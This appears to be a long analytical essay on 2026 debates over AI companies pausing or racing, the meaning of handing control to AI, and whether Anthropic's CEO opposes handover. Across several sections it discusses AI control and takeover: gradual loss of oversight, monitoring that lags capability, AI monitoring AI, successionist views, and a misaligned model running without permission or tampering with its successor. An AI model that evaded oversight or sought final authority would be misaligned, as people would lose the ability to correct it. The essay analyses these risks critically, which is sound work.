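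If the company never resumes, the rival draws level on 1 June and then decides how careful to be. The world gains three months, more than in any other row, but loses the more careful leader. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more careful the leader was, whether the rival would slow down once nobody was ahead of it, and whether the stop persuades governments to act. SURA's supporters have to count on the stop persuading governments much more than Irving does.

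If the leading company stops for a month, the world gains that month whether or not the rival joins, because the rival was behind. If the rival does join, the company keeps that month of its lead to use later. If the rival never joins, the company has three months of lead in total and can only choose when to use them. Alexander would keep them for the end, when a stronger AI can do more of the alignment research. Irving would risk one of them now for a chance that others join.

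How likely the rival must be to join depends on how much more research a month will produce later. Suppose AI will eventually make alignment research ten times as fast. A month used now produces one month's worth of research, and the same month saved until then would produce ten, so the company loses nine months' worth if the rival doesn't join. With a 10% chance that the rival joins, the shared pause would have to last about 81 months at today's research speed to make up for the risk. With a 30% chance, 21 months would be enough. If AI made the research only three times as fast, the shared pause would have to last 18 months with a 10% chance and less than five with a 30% chance.

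These figures cover only alignment research, but a shared pause would also give governments time to write laws and build ways of checking compliance. They also hold only if a month of lead saved today will still be a month when the company wants to use it. If AI research accelerates, a rival may catch up in days, in which case the company would have done better to stop early.

A company that pauses might also be unable to resume when it wants to. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause in AI as a whole would probably mean an "AI winter", a long period without funding, because investment drives progress in the short run and depends on momentum. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about something so useful.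 She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

Grace's reply is more convincing for the whole industry than for one company. If AI is valuable, somebody will eventually build it, but it may not be the company that stopped. Investors can move their money to a rival, and researchers can leave to work for one. The product work in Irving's plan should reduce this risk, since customers would keep paying during the pause.

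### Anthropic's delay beside Irving's pause

Anthropic's six-week training delay only partly matches what Irving had asked for a few weeks earlier.

| What Irving describes | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| The company says that it has stopped at least all its frontier training runs | Postponed its next frontier pretraining run, and said so on 30 November, after the delay had begun |
| It decides what the pause covers, and offers to strengthen the definition with others | Chose for itself what to postpone; Amodei wants common standards and laws, but these would cover other measures |
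| Researchers move to alignment and products | Moved more than 100 people to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens of earlier transfers |
| Training resumes if others don't follow | Will start the run when it is satisfied with its alignment and security, in January at the earliest |

The transfers come closest to what Irving asks for, and go somewhat further, because he would let researchers work on products. Anthropic's continuing small-scale research also fits the weaker of his two versions. But stopping all frontier training runs would mean also stopping large runs that tune an existing model, and Amodei announced only a delay to pretraining.

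The last row matters most. Because the start date depends only on Anthropic's own work, its rivals can't lengthen the delay by stopping too, and they lose nothing by ignoring it. In the part of November before Amodei's announcement, they couldn't have responded because they didn't know about the delay.

This doesn't make the delay less useful for its stated purpose. A company that delays to improve its alignment and security should resume when that work is done, and it would be odd to resume early because a rival had refused to join. Irving's pause is also meant to get other companies to stop, so it needs a condition that they can see and affect.

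OpenAI's pause in September was also its own decision. If the two companies had stopped for the same weeks and agreed when to resume, neither would have lost ground to the other. Anthropic could still try this in January by offering to extend its delay for as long as OpenAI and Google stop their own large runs. It would then have to judge whether they had really stopped, but its own run would already be on hold.

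### Buterin's objection

On 28 November, Buterin attacked the backup plan. He compared Alexander's post with one by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, which he found openly domineering. He called Alexander's post wise and careful by comparison, but said the two plans were essentially the same. In both, powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we must build it before the bad guys do.

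Buterin tests this with a version of the golden rule, which says that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He takes the idea partly from Alexander's own writing. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate. He argued that people who rely on the first kind can win only by coincidence.

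A lead in AI is as useful to a reckless company as to a careful one. Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese company each believe they are the most careful. If all three follow the backup plan, each will try to get ahead of the other two, and the result will be the race that all three say they fear. This could happen even if all three are sincere, because a company can overestimate how careful it is.

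Buterin also objects to how few people the backup plan includes. A global pause needs the agreement of many countries, so its supporters have to offer something to people unlike themselves. The backup plan needs only a few companies, perhaps just one. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, and that this shift explains both the crude and refined versions of the plan. He also sympathizes with companies in China and elsewhere that let anyone download their models, and these companies are among those the plan is meant to keep behind. He has only "medium confidence" in these views, and thinks anyone with more confidence is crazy.

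A small coalition also has a practical drawback, because the companies it leaves out have no reason to help it by slowing down. If they learn that the leaders plan to use the last months of the race to decide what kind of superintelligence everyone will live with, they have a reason to hurry, which would leave the leaders less time for their pause.

But the golden rule is less helpful to a careful company whose rivals are already racing. Its withdrawal could make things worse even if the world would be better off with nobody racing. Alexander's answer focuses on this situation.

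### Alexander's answer

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on the social network X. Alexander says he favours bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one, but he rejects the idea that, if bargaining fails, people should pressure whichever side they think is better to "unilaterally surrender".

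He offers several comparisons. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should do so while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes both American political parties, but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil.

In each of these cases, the better side can win without destroying itself. Ukraine's weapons will not turn on Ukraine after a victory, but a superintelligence might turn on whoever built it, however good their intentions. If it does, it matters much less which company wins. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because a country can keep its weapons without using them, while a company that wants to keep its lead has to go on building more capable AI.

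Pace suggests other comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a second group plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop one of these groups, should reward the other or arrest its members as well. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, to seize power before a worse country can.

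These comparisons also assume that some authority can stop everyone involved. The government of Mexico can arrest both groups, but no authority can yet stop every AI company. Alexander's argument is about what to do without such an authority. If one existed, he would have his first choice and wouldn't need a backup.

Pace ends with an employee whose company used to work on AI safety but has decided to build a doomsday device, as its competitor is doing, because it considers its own people more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether the employee should stay or should quit and condemn both companies. Alexander would presumably say that the slightly safer company might avoid the doom. That is a reason to stay if the extra care significantly improves the odds, but a poor one if the device would almost certainly kill everyone no matter who built it.

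## What handing control to AI means, and who favours or rejects it

If Alexander's backup plan works, and a careful company uses the last of its lead to build an aligned superintelligence, someone will have to decide how much authority to give it. Alexander's October essay, "Against Against Handover", describes several possible arrangements. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands him to favour the fifth, which he calls "God". People would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, and then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

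That would be a full handover, but people also use the word for much smaller steps. Mills's Axios report of 25 November described a view that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls this framing uncharitable, because of course people will leave some decisions to AI, as he was doing with Claude in a coding session while he wrote.

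### Four things the word can mean

Handover means giving AI ultimate authority over humanity's future, so that no person or institution can overrule the AI. The transfer is permanent if nobody can later reverse it. The table compares handover with three things people often confuse with it.

| | What the AI does | Who can change course | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating a task | Does a job whose goal a person has set | The person who set the goal | Someone chooses it |
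| Delegating decisions | Decides a whole class of cases | People who can overrule it or take the decisions back | Someone chooses it |
| Gradual loss of control | Makes more and more of the decisions that matter | People in law, but nobody in practice | Many small choices, none of them a choice to give up control |
| Handover | Has the last word on humanity's direction | Only the AI | People decide to give up control |

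A practical test of control is whether people could take a decision back if they voted to do so tomorrow. A legal right to take it back is worth little if they no longer understand the system or couldn't manage without it. Gradual loss of control can therefore have the same result as a handover, but without a moment when the public could refuse. Altman has warned about both, saying that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Only a transfer by design is a handover as defined above.

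Handover also differs from a takeover, in which AI seizes power that nobody offered it, and from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if this harms human interests. As Parekh explains Alexander's distinction, handoverists still put human interests first but think aligned AIs in control may serve them best. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, though it has a few defenders. Teslo cites the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to a larger one.

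### Four test cases

A self-driving car automates a task. The passenger chooses the destination, the car steers and brakes, and a city that dislikes the results can ban it. If every car drove itself and few people remembered how to drive, a ban would be expensive and inconvenient, but a government could still impose one.

An AI that runs medical triage, choosing which patients a doctor sees first, makes a whole class of decisions, some of them about life and death. Even with such high stakes, this is delegation rather than a handover as long as the hospital sets the priorities, doctors can overrule the AI and managers can switch it off. But the hospital could lose control over time. If the AI is usually right, a doctor who overrules it and makes a mistake may face a lawsuit, so doctors may stop overruling it. Ten years later, few of them may have enough practice to do triage themselves, and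 the managers may be afraid to switch the AI off.

An AI that designs its successor is a harder case, because its decisions affect every later system. For now, companies delegate this work. In some projects AI proposes and tests its own ideas, but people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*. The share they delegate is growing quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that AI did 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

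A company could raise that share to 90% and still have the final say, provided its staff understood each new model well enough to reject it. But the AI Security Institute points out that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation shapes the next. If the staff approved a successor whose aims they couldn't check, they would have lost control of those aims without deciding to. It would be a handover if people knowingly let the AI choose the aims of all later systems and gave those systems final authority over how the world was run.

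Suppose that AI does most of the work in an economy, and that one system decides how much income each person receives. If parliament sets the aims, such as a minimum standard of living, and can change them by an ordinary vote, it has delegated the decisions. Governments already let central banks set interest rates under laws that parliaments can amend. If parliament also let the AI choose the aims and gave up the power to replace it, parliament would be handing over control, at least of the economy. Delegating income is riskier than delegating triage because everyone would depend on the payments, including the legislators, judges and soldiers who would have to enforce any decision to take control back.

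### How the word spread in autumn 2026

In October, Williams wrote that handoverism was mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement aims to do the most good and has a lot of influence in AI safety and at Anthropic. Williams also says the general public strongly dislikes the idea.

On 22 October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he meant the industry's acceptance that AI will surpass human intelligence and increasingly run companies and governments. Ball thinks people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they like it. He "despises" it. On 18 November he published a version of the lecture, *The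 Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website, with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's.

Teslo's essay came out on 11 November, about three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. It opens with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that he thinks nobody can now prevent superintelligence, and that once it exists, he can't see any future except permanent rule by an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Five days after the essay came out, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley posted that everyone thinking about AI should learn the word "handoverism". 136,000 people had viewed his post when Parekh reproduced it.

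Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. Parekh, who reports the estimate, mentions only her first weeks of conversations with people in and around the companies as evidence for it, and no survey. The people a newcomer meets in a few weeks may not be typical, and those with startling opinions are easier to remember.

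The meaning of "some version" also matters. Parekh says Teslo found some people who welcome rule by a benevolent superintelligence and others who are resigned to it as a way to avoid something worse. Williams cites Teslo's figure as the share of the community that "supports" handover, which is a stronger claim. The man at the start of Teslo's essay expects a handover but doesn't want one, so he might count towards the 30 to 40% as Teslo describes it but not as Williams does.

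### Arguments for handover

Alexander argues that an aligned superintelligence would make better decisions than people do. It would know more than any government and wouldn't have to win elections or please donors. If it could end poverty or prevent wars more reliably than human leaders, people would be accepting avoidable deaths by keeping control.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to be given control. Alexander's proposal depends on getting that judgement right, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. Even if the AI were perfectly honest and well-meaning, and could predict the effect of a tax on employment better than any economist, people would still disagree about how much employment to give up for greater equality. Alexander could answer that a wise AI would settle such disagreements more fairly than politicians do, but the people who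 lost would have to trust its idea of fairness, with no later election in which to try again.

Others argue that handover will happen whether or not anyone wants it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who finds it easy to oppose handover in principle but thinks that for decades the organisations that succeeded were the ones that bet on AI. In roon's view, these organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals. If a company lets AI do all its purchasing and undercuts a rival whose managers approve every order, the rival has to copy it or lose customers. Armies and governments could face similar pressure.

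Ball answers that people have overestimated how quickly AI will displace humans. He says that believers in the silent consensus would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is if they had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today. This is reasonable evidence about the speed of the change but weaker evidence about where it will end, since today's AI still needs people for much of the work. Ball admits he could be wrong, and says that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to be abandoned.

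Another of Teslo's observations, which Mowshowitz quotes, is a better answer to the claim of inevitability. She says some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If so, the outcome seems inevitable to each of them partly because the others are still building. Laws and treaties can sometimes solve problems of this kind, though nobody has yet agreed on a law or treaty for superintelligence.

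The argument that handover is better than extinction leaves out other outcomes. Nearly everyone would choose a benevolent ruler over death, but the man Teslo spoke to saw only those two options because he assumed that nobody can stop superintelligence. Anyone who thinks a treaty is possible has another option. Handover also reduces the risk of extinction only if the AI is aligned. If it isn't, people who give it final authority lose any remaining chance to stop it.

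### Arguments against handover

Teslo's main objection is that people would lose self-determination. She writes that even if handing control to AI went well, people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She adds that hardly anyone has explained how people would remain useful to one another.

A defender of handover could reply that most people don't steer civilisation now. A shop assistant has almost no influence over interest rates or foreign policy, and might have much more freedom in daily life if a generous AI ran the economy. That is true of individuals, but people acting together have changed the direction of whole countries through unions, parties and protest movements, and after a handover they could do so only if the AI let them.

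Teslo also asks where most of humanity would give its consent. A vote is one possible answer, and a handover that most people had approved would have a much better claim to legitimacy than one arranged by a company. But voters in a democracy can normally reverse their decision later, while a permanent handover would also bind people born after the vote. If Williams is right about public opinion, the vote would fail anyway.

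TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* takes its headline from Altman's warning that a handover of control can't be reversed. This is a reason to wait, because a society that keeps control this year can still give it up next year. Waiting would do harm if it delayed cures for diseases, but people could let AI do medical research without giving it final authority over everything else. Irreversibility is not a reason to prefer a serious risk of extinction to a handover, though, because extinction is irreversible too.

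Someone might try to avoid the problem by building an AI that returns power whenever people ask. If it did so reliably, people would keep the final authority and would only have delegated power. If the AI could refuse, they would be relying on its promise to give power back.

### What the opponents of handover propose

OpenAI's leaders have rejected handover several times. In early November, Altman warned against surrendering decision-making power to advanced AI, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. At a New York Times event with Brockman on 18 November, Altman said they both thought handover was a terrible idea and disagreed only about how to keep people in control. Brockman said that monitoring, for example, would need new technology, according to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian-language article *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де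 штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме*.

They went further in their statement of 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future by building it. They think every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. This commitment clearly rules out a deliberate handover, but it is less clear how it would prevent a gradual loss of control in which no single step looks like surrender. The statement partly addresses this by making the first capability limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but it doesn't specify where that limit should be.

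Ball's team at OpenAI works on the institutions people would need to stay in charge. Ball (2026) launched the team's blog in August with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, where he said the team wanted to find out how a free society should change to preserve individual rights and agency. Two months later, he told his Harvard audience that a "positive vision for our institutional future" was still missing.

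Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, also denies being part of the silent consensus. Amodei has rejected handover as well, though Williams doesn't believe him.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to be able to see how close companies are to a handover. According to Mowshowitz, it has asked for reports on how far companies have automated their AI development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of how a company could lose control of a model it uses internally. A misaligned model might start running without permission, or tamper with its successor.

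The reports Apollo wants would be most useful against gradual loss of control, which is easy to miss because each step is small. A government would learn, for example, that the automated share of a company's research had risen from 26% to 60%. It would still need evaluators inside the company to find out whether the staff could understand the results and were willing to reject them.

### Whether rejecting handover amounts to a plan

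Mowshowitz opposes handover too, and he praised OpenAI's statement. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, also wrote that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan". His argument has four steps:

1. Once superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people to hand control to it.
2. Every known way of resisting those forces is either so unstable that it would fall apart or leads to something even worse.
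3. Handover is itself a bad outcome that most people don't want.
4. Unless someone finds a better plan, people should therefore not build superintelligence.

Two examples show why the second step is plausible. If one government kept sole control of an aligned superintelligence, humans would still be in charge, but a handful of them might have more power than any dictator in history. If everyone had their own superintelligence, people who let theirs act freely would tend to outcompete and gradually replace those who insisted on approving each decision.

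Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted and have nothing better to offer. He says they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AIs will work out the details together. He sees no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence, but he argues that even an aligned one would leave people without a good way to stay in charge.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, has proposed a way to keep people in control. In Mowshowitz's account, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak doesn't think this will happen on the present course, which he expects to end in a rapid loss of control. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce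 one.

The cap matters because researchers need time to adapt their monitoring as AI improves. Suppose they need six months each time capability doubles. If it doubles once a year, they can keep up. If it doubles every three months, then after a year their monitoring has caught up with only two of the four doublings, and they are supervising models four times as capable as any their tools can handle. AI could help them work faster, but only if they could trust its help.

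Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type but thinks it confirms that there is no plan. That is a little harsh, because Barak describes a future in which people keep control and says what would have to be true for it to last. The waiting periods and research caps that Amodei and the AI Futures Project want are attempts to supply what is missing, although none of them is law yet. But Mowshowitz is right that nobody could carry out Barak's plan today.

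Even with slower progress, people would have to trust reports they may be unable to check if AI did most of the monitoring. They would still be in control if they could compare the work of several independently built monitors and replace one that failed. If they had to accept every report, they would have gradually lost control, even if every model behaved well.

Mowshowitz's answer could be unstable too. He expects competition to push people towards handover, but it already pushes companies to build superintelligence, and *AI 2040* warns that an international shutdown might collapse within a decade or so. His argument therefore works only if stopping companies from building superintelligence is easier than stopping people from giving it power afterwards. It probably is easier, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres now, whereas later they might have to restrain people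 advised by something much cleverer than the inspectors.

Mowshowitz's argument also doesn't show that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He says it would be "really good" if someone came up with a better plan, so he could change his mind if one appeared. Altman and Brockman also say they would rather not build superintelligence than surrender control to it. But Mowshowitz wants a plan before anyone continues towards superintelligence, while OpenAI is continuing towards a first limit that it hasn't yet set.

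## Whether Amodei's rejection of handover is credible

Amodei has said that he personally rejects handover, but the Axios report he was answering on 25 November was mainly about his staff. He could sincerely oppose handover while many of his employees favour it. The company's products could also lead to a gradual loss of control even if nobody at Anthropic wanted one. Connor Williams does not believe the denial, and bases his case on Amodei's writing and his colleagues' statements. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects to the project itself, regardless of what anyone at the company believes about handover.

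### The report in Axios

Mills's unnamed sources were "familiar with internal discussions" at Anthropic, so they could be current staff, former staff or people who heard about the discussions second-hand. She doesn't estimate how many employees hold the view. She calls it common inside the company, but elsewhere describes a consensus "among some employees", which could be a small group.

Supporters of the view compare it to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, or not at all. Likewise, they think, if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. But self-driving cars only automate a task, so the comparison does little to settle who should set the aims.

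The report also uses several descriptions as if they meant the same thing. It says people inside Anthropic want humanity to "surrender some decision-making power", or to hand over authority, and that critics say this could lead to forfeiting free will. Someone could easily accept giving up some decision-making power but be horrified by the loss of free will.

Mills set these views against statements by rival executives. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written on 22 November, after a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic, that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball told Mills that the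 "silent consensus" was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it liked it. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, although he supports connecting brains to computers to give people a continued advantage.

None of the critics had named Anthropic in public. Mowshowitz thinks the phrase "top AI executives" is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. Anthropic's competitors gain if the public thinks its leaders want to give up human control, which is a reason to be careful with the competitors' account of Anthropic's beliefs. This incentive doesn't show that Mills's sources on the staff were wrong.

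An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often publicly supported human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Both claims could be true even if many employees expect a handover. After Amodei attacked the report, Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its story and had covered Anthropic's response at length, according to Castro.

### Amodei's answer

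In his post on X, Amodei wrote that the need for democratic control of AI was a constant theme in the hundreds of pages of essays he had published. He said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) reports that he also said the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he called such a government a "terrible idea".

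The most important part of Amodei's denial is his comparison of handover with autocracy. People have often defended autocrats by saying that one capable ruler can act faster and more competently than a parliament. Amodei's answer is that people are entitled to govern themselves even if somebody else would do it better. This rules out benevolent handover as well as disastrous handover, because it doesn't depend on the AI being misaligned. Someone who objected only because today's AI is too unreliable to govern could accept handover once researchers had solved alignment, but it would still be wrong on Amodei's stated principle.

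He then accused Axios of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks automation can save lives and bring economic gains, but he doesn't want as much of it as possible. Companies might have to slow or stop some uses to give society time to adapt to lost jobs. People might also want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they continue to understand and control what matters to them. He wants governments, companies, individuals and society to share these decisions, according to a second report by 凤凰网.

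Amodei also wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He repeated Anthropic's position from earlier in November that it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build the next frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding. "May" was a cautious word for a process he considers so dangerous. His second essay, five days later, was firmer and proposed the legal waiting period.

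Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". They repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool", he wrote, but every company keeps releasing models that automate more work while saying it understands the risks and has safeguards. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The accusation seems largely fair, but if releasing similar products makes his rivals' assurances less convincing, it also weakens his own.

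Amodei separates governing from doing tasks, but a lot of work falls between the two. An AI that does medical triage, for instance, performs a task and also exercises power over people. His earlier remarks are mostly about decisions of this kind, and BNN Bloomberg noted that he didn't address those remarks in his post.

### Why Williams doesn't believe him

Williams uses "handoverism" to mean support for a complete transfer of authority. Evidence that Amodei wants AI to do more jobs, or to make more decisions that people can reverse, therefore isn't enough to show that he is a handoverist.

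Williams makes the charge on the grounds that a reader can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have said much more explicit things.

Before 25 November, a reader of Amodei's essays might reasonably have suspected him of favouring handover, but he has now said plainly that he doesn't. To go on disbelieving him, Williams needs either very strong evidence from before the denial or a good reason to discount it.

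There is good reason to discount Amodei's denial somewhat, because nearly any chief executive in his position would have denied the report whether or not it was true. Anthropic had been a public company for six days, and handover is very unpopular with voters. Politicians had also begun to use the issue. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God had given humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". Amodei's remarks from when he had less to lose, including those his critics quote, are better evidence.

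Colleagues' explicit statements are more direct evidence about the company than about Amodei. He has chosen many of the people around him, so their opinions are some evidence of which views he finds acceptable. But a company's leaders can disagree about a decision none of them has to make yet. Colleagues may also be predicting that AI will end up in charge, hoping that it will, or describing something Anthropic intends to do. Only the last would directly contradict Amodei's denial, since he could hardly be unaware of such a plan. At least one prominent member of staff, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, has disavowed the silent consensus.

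### The remarks and the slide

Mills collected several of Amodei's statements from interviews and essays, along with a slide from an old Anthropic presentation. These sources support different senses of handover.

| Evidence | What it supports | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, February 2026: AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" | Delegating decisions | He also wants people to stay in charge in many cases |
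| Interview, February 2026: fully autonomous weapons | Delegating decisions, including decisions to kill | It applies only if adversaries deploy them first |
| Interview, November 2024: AI systems leading research | Delegation, with a risk of gradual loss of control | It is a prediction |
| "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024: AI distributing resources | Delegation, or a handover of the economy | It is one possibility among several |
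| Slide: "utopia ruled by god in a box" | Handover, if the author meant it literally | The words are probably not Amodei's |

The first remark comes from an interview with The New York Times, in which Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. The remark would fit a hospital that let AI choose drug doses because it made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors, and that could take the job back if the results got worse. It fits that case just as well as it fits a wish to give AI power over life and death, which is how it can sound when quoted alone.

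Mills also quotes Amodei as expecting that people will often want "to stay in charge", even when AI would decide better. This is close to the principle in his November post that better decisions are not a sufficient reason to give up control. Together, the two remarks suggest that he would delegate a lot but keep some decisions for people on principle, though he doesn't specify which decisions in either.

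In an interview with CBS the same month, Amodei said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. A government with such weapons would still decide whether to go to war, and could in theory withdraw them. But if both sides' weapons reacted faster than officers could follow, the side that put people back in charge might lose. Both governments could then lose control of their weapons without having chosen to. His argument shows how this could happen, since he would accept the weapons because an enemy had them.

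In the 2024 interview, Amodei was discussing research. He predicted that AI systems would head laboratories, much as professors direct graduate students now, and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". Someone can expect this without wanting it, and a university could still close a laboratory that an AI ran. An AI-run laboratory would be a more serious matter if it were designing the AI's successor, and Amodei now says there may have to be limits on that work.

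The passage in "Machines of Loving Grace", his essay on the benefits of powerful AI, is harder to reconcile with his denial. Amodei imagines an economy in which AI systems give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He adds that the AI's judgement could be derived from human values. Deciding who gets what, and why, is one of the main things governments do, so this isn't clearly just a task under his distinction between governing and doing tasks.

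Whether it would be a handover depends on whether people could still change the AI's aims, and Amodei's phrase about human values leaves that open. Of Amodei's own words that Mills quotes, this passage gives Williams the most support, but it is a speculation from two years earlier, and Amodei offers the idea as one possibility without recommending it.

The slide is the only item that mentions AI ruling anyone. According to Mills, it was a "product vision" slide from several years ago that came to light during litigation, and it described the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz appears to mean the same slide when he mentions the closest thing to support for handover that he could find. He says it came from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for which safeguards its models need as they become more capable.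 He doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval, and says it wasn't Amodei talking.

The difference between the two accounts matters because a product vision would describe what the company hoped to build, whereas a slide in a talk about safety rules could have been a joke or one employee's sketch of how a safe superintelligence might work. The phrase is also confused, because an AI "in a box" is one that people have contained, and a contained AI doesn't rule. The phrase is reasonable evidence that somebody at Anthropic once thought about the future in these terms and that colleagues may have found it acceptable, but it is poor evidence of what Amodei believed in 2023 and even weaker evidence of what he believes now.

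### Amodei's earlier statements about democracy

Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements, apparently with some help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus. He found them consistent, but he could not check what Amodei says in private.

Some of the statements date from well before the Axios report. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei suggested that AI might leave democracy as "the only viable form of government", and compared this to how the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. In *The Post-Ideological Pose*, Brock (2026) criticises the passage for treating a political question as one that technology will settle.

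Brock's criticism points to a weakness in the January essay as evidence of Amodei's views on handover. If democracy deserves support because it will work, then someone who found that an AI governed better would have a reason to abandon it. In November, Amodei put legitimacy above efficiency, which is a defence of democracy that holds even if an AI would govern better. His public position therefore became firmer. A sceptic could attribute the change to bad publicity, though Amodei may simply have had no earlier occasion to state the principle.

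Claude's training is a different kind of evidence, because it takes Anthropic effort and affects millions of conversations. It counts against the idea that the company wants AI to take charge now, but it is weak evidence of what the company wants in the distant future. Someone who hoped to hand authority to a trustworthy AI in ten years would also want today's models to accept correction, since people would need to find and fix the models' faults first.

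On the public evidence, Amodei favours delegating far more to AI than most people would probably accept today, and he has speculated about arrangements that could amount to a partial handover. He has not recommended giving AI final authority over humanity's future, and he now opposes it on a principle that would still apply if AI improved. Williams is right that the denial alone proves little, but Amodei's earlier remarks don't show it is false.

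### What the staff believe and where the company is heading

Much less is known about what Anthropic's employees think. If Mills's sources are accurate, some employees expect a handover and approve of it. The AI developer who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent machine worked at "one of the big AI labs", which may or may not be Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at the company, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". That fear might lead someone to accept a benevolent AI ruler as the lesser evil, or make them especially unwilling to trust one.

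The employees' views could matter even if Amodei doesn't share them. Employees decide in detail how Claude behaves, which tools it gets and when a person has to approve its work, and Amodei's principles wouldn't necessarily affect those decisions. Engineers who think a handover is inevitable have less reason to spend time on keeping people able to manage without AI.

Anthropic is delegating more of its own work to Claude. In June it disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to 凤凰网. By September the share was over 90%, and Claude was speeding up development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is a task in Amodei's sense, and his engineers can still reject what Claude writes. But as Claude's share grows, they have more code to check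 and get less practice writing it themselves.

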